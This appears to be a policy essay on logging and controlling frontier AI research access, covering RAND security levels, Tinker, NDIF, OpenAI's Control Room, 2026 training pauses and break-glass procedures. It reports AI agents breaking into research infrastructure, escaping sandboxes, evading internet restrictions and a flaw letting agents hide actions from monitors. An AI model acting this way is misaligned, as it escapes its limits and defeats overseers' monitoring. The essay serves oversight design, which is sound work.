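The cap on outbound data works against theft because weights are far larger than text, but this also means it does almost nothing about hidden use. RAND advises companies to treat the weights as no more than a tenth of their actual size, in case a thief could make do with part of them, and to let out less than 1% of that reduced size per year. For a one-terabyte model, the limit comes to about 114 kilobytes an hour, enough for more than 28,000 tokens. Tightening the cap wouldn't help much, because one low enough to stop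 someone from reading a few harmful answers would also stop nearly all research.

RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. These examples don't fit together well. One account could take out 12 gigabytes a year, which is over 1% of a terabyte, and all 50 could take out 600 gigabytes a year, enough for a 4-bit copy of a trillion-weight model. A company would have to choose its own numbers based on the total for all accounts.

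Alternative C relies on people being unable to carry much information out of the room in their heads or on paper. That limit protects a terabyte of numbers, but someone could copy out a page of instructions by hand in ten minutes.

RAND describes misuse of legitimate APIs as important but outside its study. Its third-level rules for sensitive interactions, such as tight access controls and a security review beforehand, apply to "access to the weights themselves rather than using them for inference". An employee might therefore need only an ordinary account to ask the model a question, even though copying the weights would need several people's approval.

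The same level does include some monitoring of questions. The company should look for attempts to get around the model's refusals, requests about dangerous content and unusual patterns in a person's use over many sessions. This could catch an employee who asks how to make a weapon. An executive's request for help planning a purge of the company's board might not match anything on the list, so an investigator would need the text.

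A developer could still turn all three alternatives into logged interfaces. Alternative B would be especially easy to log because everything a researcher sends in or takes out passes through two narrow channels. A full record of what left the server would take up at most 3.5 gigabytes a year, and it would include everything the researcher could have read, provided she had no other way to see the screen or files. For alternative C, the machines in the room could record each session, but reviewers would have to read the records inside the room or follow a strict procedure to bring them out.

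### Tinker: training through an API

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, already sells fine-tuning through restricted functions. Its service, Tinker, trains open-weight models on the company's hardware while the customer's program runs on an ordinary computer. According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the service covers models from one billion to more than a trillion parameters, so the approach works at roughly frontier size.

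Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* documents the functions a customer can call. Suppose a researcher wants to train a model to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning:

1. Her program sends a problem to a sampling function, and the server returns 16 attempts.
2. She scores the attempts with her own code, on her own machine.
3. She sends the attempts back with their scores to a function called forward_backward, which runs the model over them and calculates the gradients.
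4. She calls optim_step, and the server updates the model.
5. She repeats this for thousands of problems and tells the server to save a checkpoint.

She can also write her own loss function, which receives the log probabilities the model gave to particular tokens. This is much narrower than the unrestricted loss functions RAND warned about. A security team would still have to check that nobody could recover too much from the probabilities.

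Tinker doesn't adjust all of a model's weights. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original table of weights W alone and trains two much smaller tables, A and B, whose product it adds:

W_new = W + BA

For a table with 7,168 rows and columns, ordinary fine-tuning changes about 51 million numbers. LoRA with 32 columns in B and 32 rows in A trains about 459,000, or 0.9% as many. Thinking Machines believes this performs as well as full fine-tuning for many purposes, especially reinforcement learning, but a developer training its flagship model might not want to be limited to LoRA. Together AI's *API Reference* describes a similar set of functions that can train either LoRA tables or the full weights, so the limit comes from Tinker's design and not from training through an API.

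The limits on interpretability and architecture research matter more. None of the documented training functions returns activations, so interpretability researchers would need another way to get them. Someone inventing a new architecture couldn't use the service either, because it offers only models the company has already set up.

In Tinker's arrangement, the main advantage for oversight is that every prompt, answer and training example has to reach the company's servers as tokens, so the servers could log them whatever the researcher's program does. Thinking Machines' *Data Model & Permissions* explains that the company groups its records by organisation, project and session, with training runs, checkpoints and sampling clients under each session. A developer that used the same structure could trace each prompt to its session and the checkpoint that produced the answer.

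The code that scores the answers would stay on the researcher's machine, and the service would have no record of which answers she reads. If she runs her own loss function locally, the service receives the tokens and each token's weight in the loss, but not the rest of the data she used. An investigator could see what the model learned from but might have to ask her why she scored one answer higher than another.

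A log would also need to record weight versions carefully. Tinker can let a sampling client pick up new weights during training, and for a while some servers may run the new version while others run the old one.

Tinker isn't meant to keep weights secret. Customers can download the weights they train, and the original models are already public. A frontier developer that borrowed the design would have to remove downloads or require approval for them. Otherwise, a researcher could train a model through the logged interface, download it and run it elsewhere, where the interface can't log its use.

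### NDIF: interpretability on a remote model

Interpretability researchers need to read and change a model's activations, so their interface has to accept code that does this. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) describes one such interface. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) hosts large models for academic researchers, with funding from the US National Science Foundation. Researchers send it experiments using software called NNsight.

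A researcher writes her code on her own computer much as she would for a local model. In Bau's example, she sends the prompt "hello" to a model with a trillion parameters, replaces the output of one component in a chosen layer, saves the activations from another and asks for a gradient. NNsight works out the sequence of steps, including where her changes fit among the model's own, and sends the experiment to NDIF instead of running it on her machine. The service runs the model with her changes and returns only the results she asked to save.

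According to Bau, this lets researchers access activations and gradients, change the model's internals, and fine-tune it without receiving a copy of the weights. That would be enough for an experiment like Anthropic's swap of Soccer for Rugby.

Such a service could keep a better record than researchers usually keep themselves. With remote execution, the service must receive the prompt, the chosen layers and the code for each change before running them. If it saved every request with the checkpoint's identity, an investigator could see how the researcher had altered the model and rerun the experiment.

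It is less certain whether frontier developers could use this approach for their own models. NDIF's initial mission covered models with published weights, such as Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3. Bau proposes that other providers could later host closed models with technical protections, including limits on how much data users can download. He argues that researchers could do "the full range of legitimate work" with minimal downloads, because their analysis can run next to the model. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about limiting output. Some thought a company could do so without seriously hindering legitimate use, while others thought such limits were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

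How easily research could move behind a logged interface probably depends on the experiment. A researcher who only needs to know how often a swap changes the model's answer can download a few numbers. Someone exploring an unfamiliar model may want to examine millions of activations in different ways, and would have to move her plotting and analysis software to the server. That is inconvenient, but a developer's researchers already do most of their computing on remote clusters.

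### Control Room as a partial example

OpenAI has partly put its research behind a common interface. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system connects "every research inference workload", including rollout generation, evaluations and data processing. OpenAI could do this because, as Raj reports, its inference software has fewer and more uniform paths than its research programs.

The company also checks continuously for models running outside the system, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian-language news report. This check is important because how completely a common interface covers model use depends on how well the company finds people who bypass it.

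If Control Room doesn't already log prompts and answers, adding a log should be fairly easy, because every request already passes a central check. For the routes it covers, the remaining obstacles are mostly questions of who may read the log and how long the company keeps it.

Outsiders know little about how well the system works. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't published independent tests, the number of jobs it has stopped, or how many of those stops were false alarms. CIOL also says that a stopped job's own program may keep running, but it can't get more output from the model.

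### What developers paused in 2026

Until 2026, little public evidence showed whether a frontier developer could stop its internal work without seriously damaging its business. Then OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of theirs, mostly because their models had broken into systems they weren't supposed to reach.

| When in 2026 | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | OpenAI: staff access to a model trained for very long tasks | Not stated; OpenAI restored limited access with new monitoring |
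| From 20 July | OpenAI: frontier models on research clusters, in runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Limited code execution returned "fairly quickly", but many workloads were still paused on 18 August |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Not stated |
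| Announced 31 August | Anthropic: external cyber evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | 11 days |

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in July OpenAI shut down the container service used for training, which provides the packaged environments where programs run, on the day it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI then reviewed the affected workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. It prioritized safety and alignment research when moving work to the new, more secure environments.

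While its largest run was on hold, OpenAI used smaller models or shorter runs as a partial substitute, training and evaluating at smaller scale to study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. In September, OpenAI stressed that the summer pause "did not halt all research".

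Its next pause began on 20 September, after an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the pause covered training, evaluation and tool-based use of the most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference of our frontier models" on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the models no longer had internet access.

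Even then, OpenAI kept running some agents. It had teams of them try to break out of its research environments, and they found ways to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. The company fixed these problems before it resumed training. A pause that lasts until safeguards are good enough will usually need an exception like this, because someone has to run a capable model to test the safeguards, and those runs deserve especially good records.

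Anthropic's measures were narrower. It said in its 31 August post that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian news report from November, says that Anthropic had also postponed a stage of pre-training to strengthen security and temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access. Neither company had stopped all frontier work. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than seven weeks after its second training pause ended.

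These cases show that training, tool-based evaluations and even staff's use of agents can stop for days or weeks. They are weaker evidence that this work could stop for longer, since a researcher can spend two weeks analysing old results but not two years. They also provide little evidence about interpretability, debugging or ordinary questions to a chatbot, because the announced pauses didn't clearly cover them.

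The cost isn't public in any useful detail. OpenAI says meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no amount and doesn't separate the effect of the pauses from that of the engineering work. Both companies also chose what to stop and when to start again, so a regulator considering a mandatory pause would still have to find out how much it would harm a company that hadn't chosen it.

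### Speed, cost and emergencies

Researchers have good reason to worry that a logged interface would slow them down. New ideas often need unusual code, and an interface supports only the functions its designers anticipated. If a researcher has to wait three weeks for the security team to approve a new function, she may give up on the experiment or look for a way around the rules. RAND's requirements would add delays for sensitive actions.

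But a shared service can also save time. Tinker's customers can switch models by editing a single string in their code, because the company handles running the training across many chips. Bau similarly argues that NDIF saves each research group from having to work out how to run a trillion-parameter model, which needs several terabytes of memory across several machines. A developer could make the logged service the easiest way to do common work and allow custom code on a secured server for the rest.

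Logging should hardly affect speed, because a server can save a few kilobytes of text while it generates the next answer. Checking the text with other models takes a lot of compute. OpenAI estimates roughly 20% extra, so a workload that uses 1,000 chips for inference would need about 200 more for monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that this overhead applies to internal research and that OpenAI hasn't said what share of its computing it monitors. A developer without enough compute to check everything can still log everything and search the logs when it has a reason to.

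Moving existing programs to a new interface takes substantial engineering effort. Four weeks after it discovered the July breach, OpenAI still hadn't moved a significant number of workloads to its more secure environments. But less than four months after the breach, it announced Control Room, which was already running across its research infrastructure. That suggests a large developer can add a central check within months if it treats the work as urgent, although OpenAI may have begun some of it earlier.

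A logged interface may still have gaps. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this. An interface therefore needs regular testing by people trying to evade its log.

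Emergencies are a harder problem. If the logging service fails, the developer has to choose between running models without a record and not running them. With Control Room, OpenAI chose not to run them. According to The Insider, this applied to frontier research first, and the company planned to extend it to other research within days. Researchers can tolerate losing an hour of work, but a hospital or bank that depends on a model may not be able to go an hour without it.

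A central control system can also cause the emergency. In July 2025, OpenAI made a faulty change to a cluster that was meant to manage low-priority work but also managed some of its service to customers (OpenAI, 2025). One model's API had more failed requests for about 20 minutes, and ChatGPT's search feature had more errors for about 35. Engineers fixed the problem by restoring the previous code. The incident was small, but it shows the risk of making every model depend on one new system. It also shows that engineers can fix some emergencies without querying a model, since here they only needed permission to change software.

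Others do. An engineer may have to send test prompts straight to a broken server at three in the morning while the normal interface is unavailable. Security teams in other industries handle such cases with what they call break-glass access, after the glass cover on a fire alarm. A version for model weights could work like this:

1. The engineer states the problem, the server and the checkpoint she needs.
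2. A second person on call approves the request. If nobody answers within a few minutes, she can go ahead alone, but the system immediately alerts the security team and a senior manager outside her own team.
3. She receives a credential that works only on that server and expires after an hour.
4. Separate access software records her commands and everything on her screen, and stores the recording where she can't edit it.
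5. Someone from another team reads the recording the next working day and checks it against the stated problem.
6. The company restarts the server from approved software, so that any changes she made don't remain.

Parts of this come from RAND's third level, which requires several people to approve copying weights and bans a "force submit" button that skips the approval of security-relevant code. RAND's fifth level is much stricter. It puts security before availability, and engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical production fault. Few companies could run a commercial service that way today, so a recorded exception is more realistic for most of them.

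The procedure has to apply to executives as well, since they are the most able to demand an exception and other staff would find their use hardest to question. The developer should count how often anyone uses the procedure. A reviewer can look carefully at every case if engineers need it twice a month, but if they need it twice a day, the normal interface probably lacks something they need, and the developer should add it.
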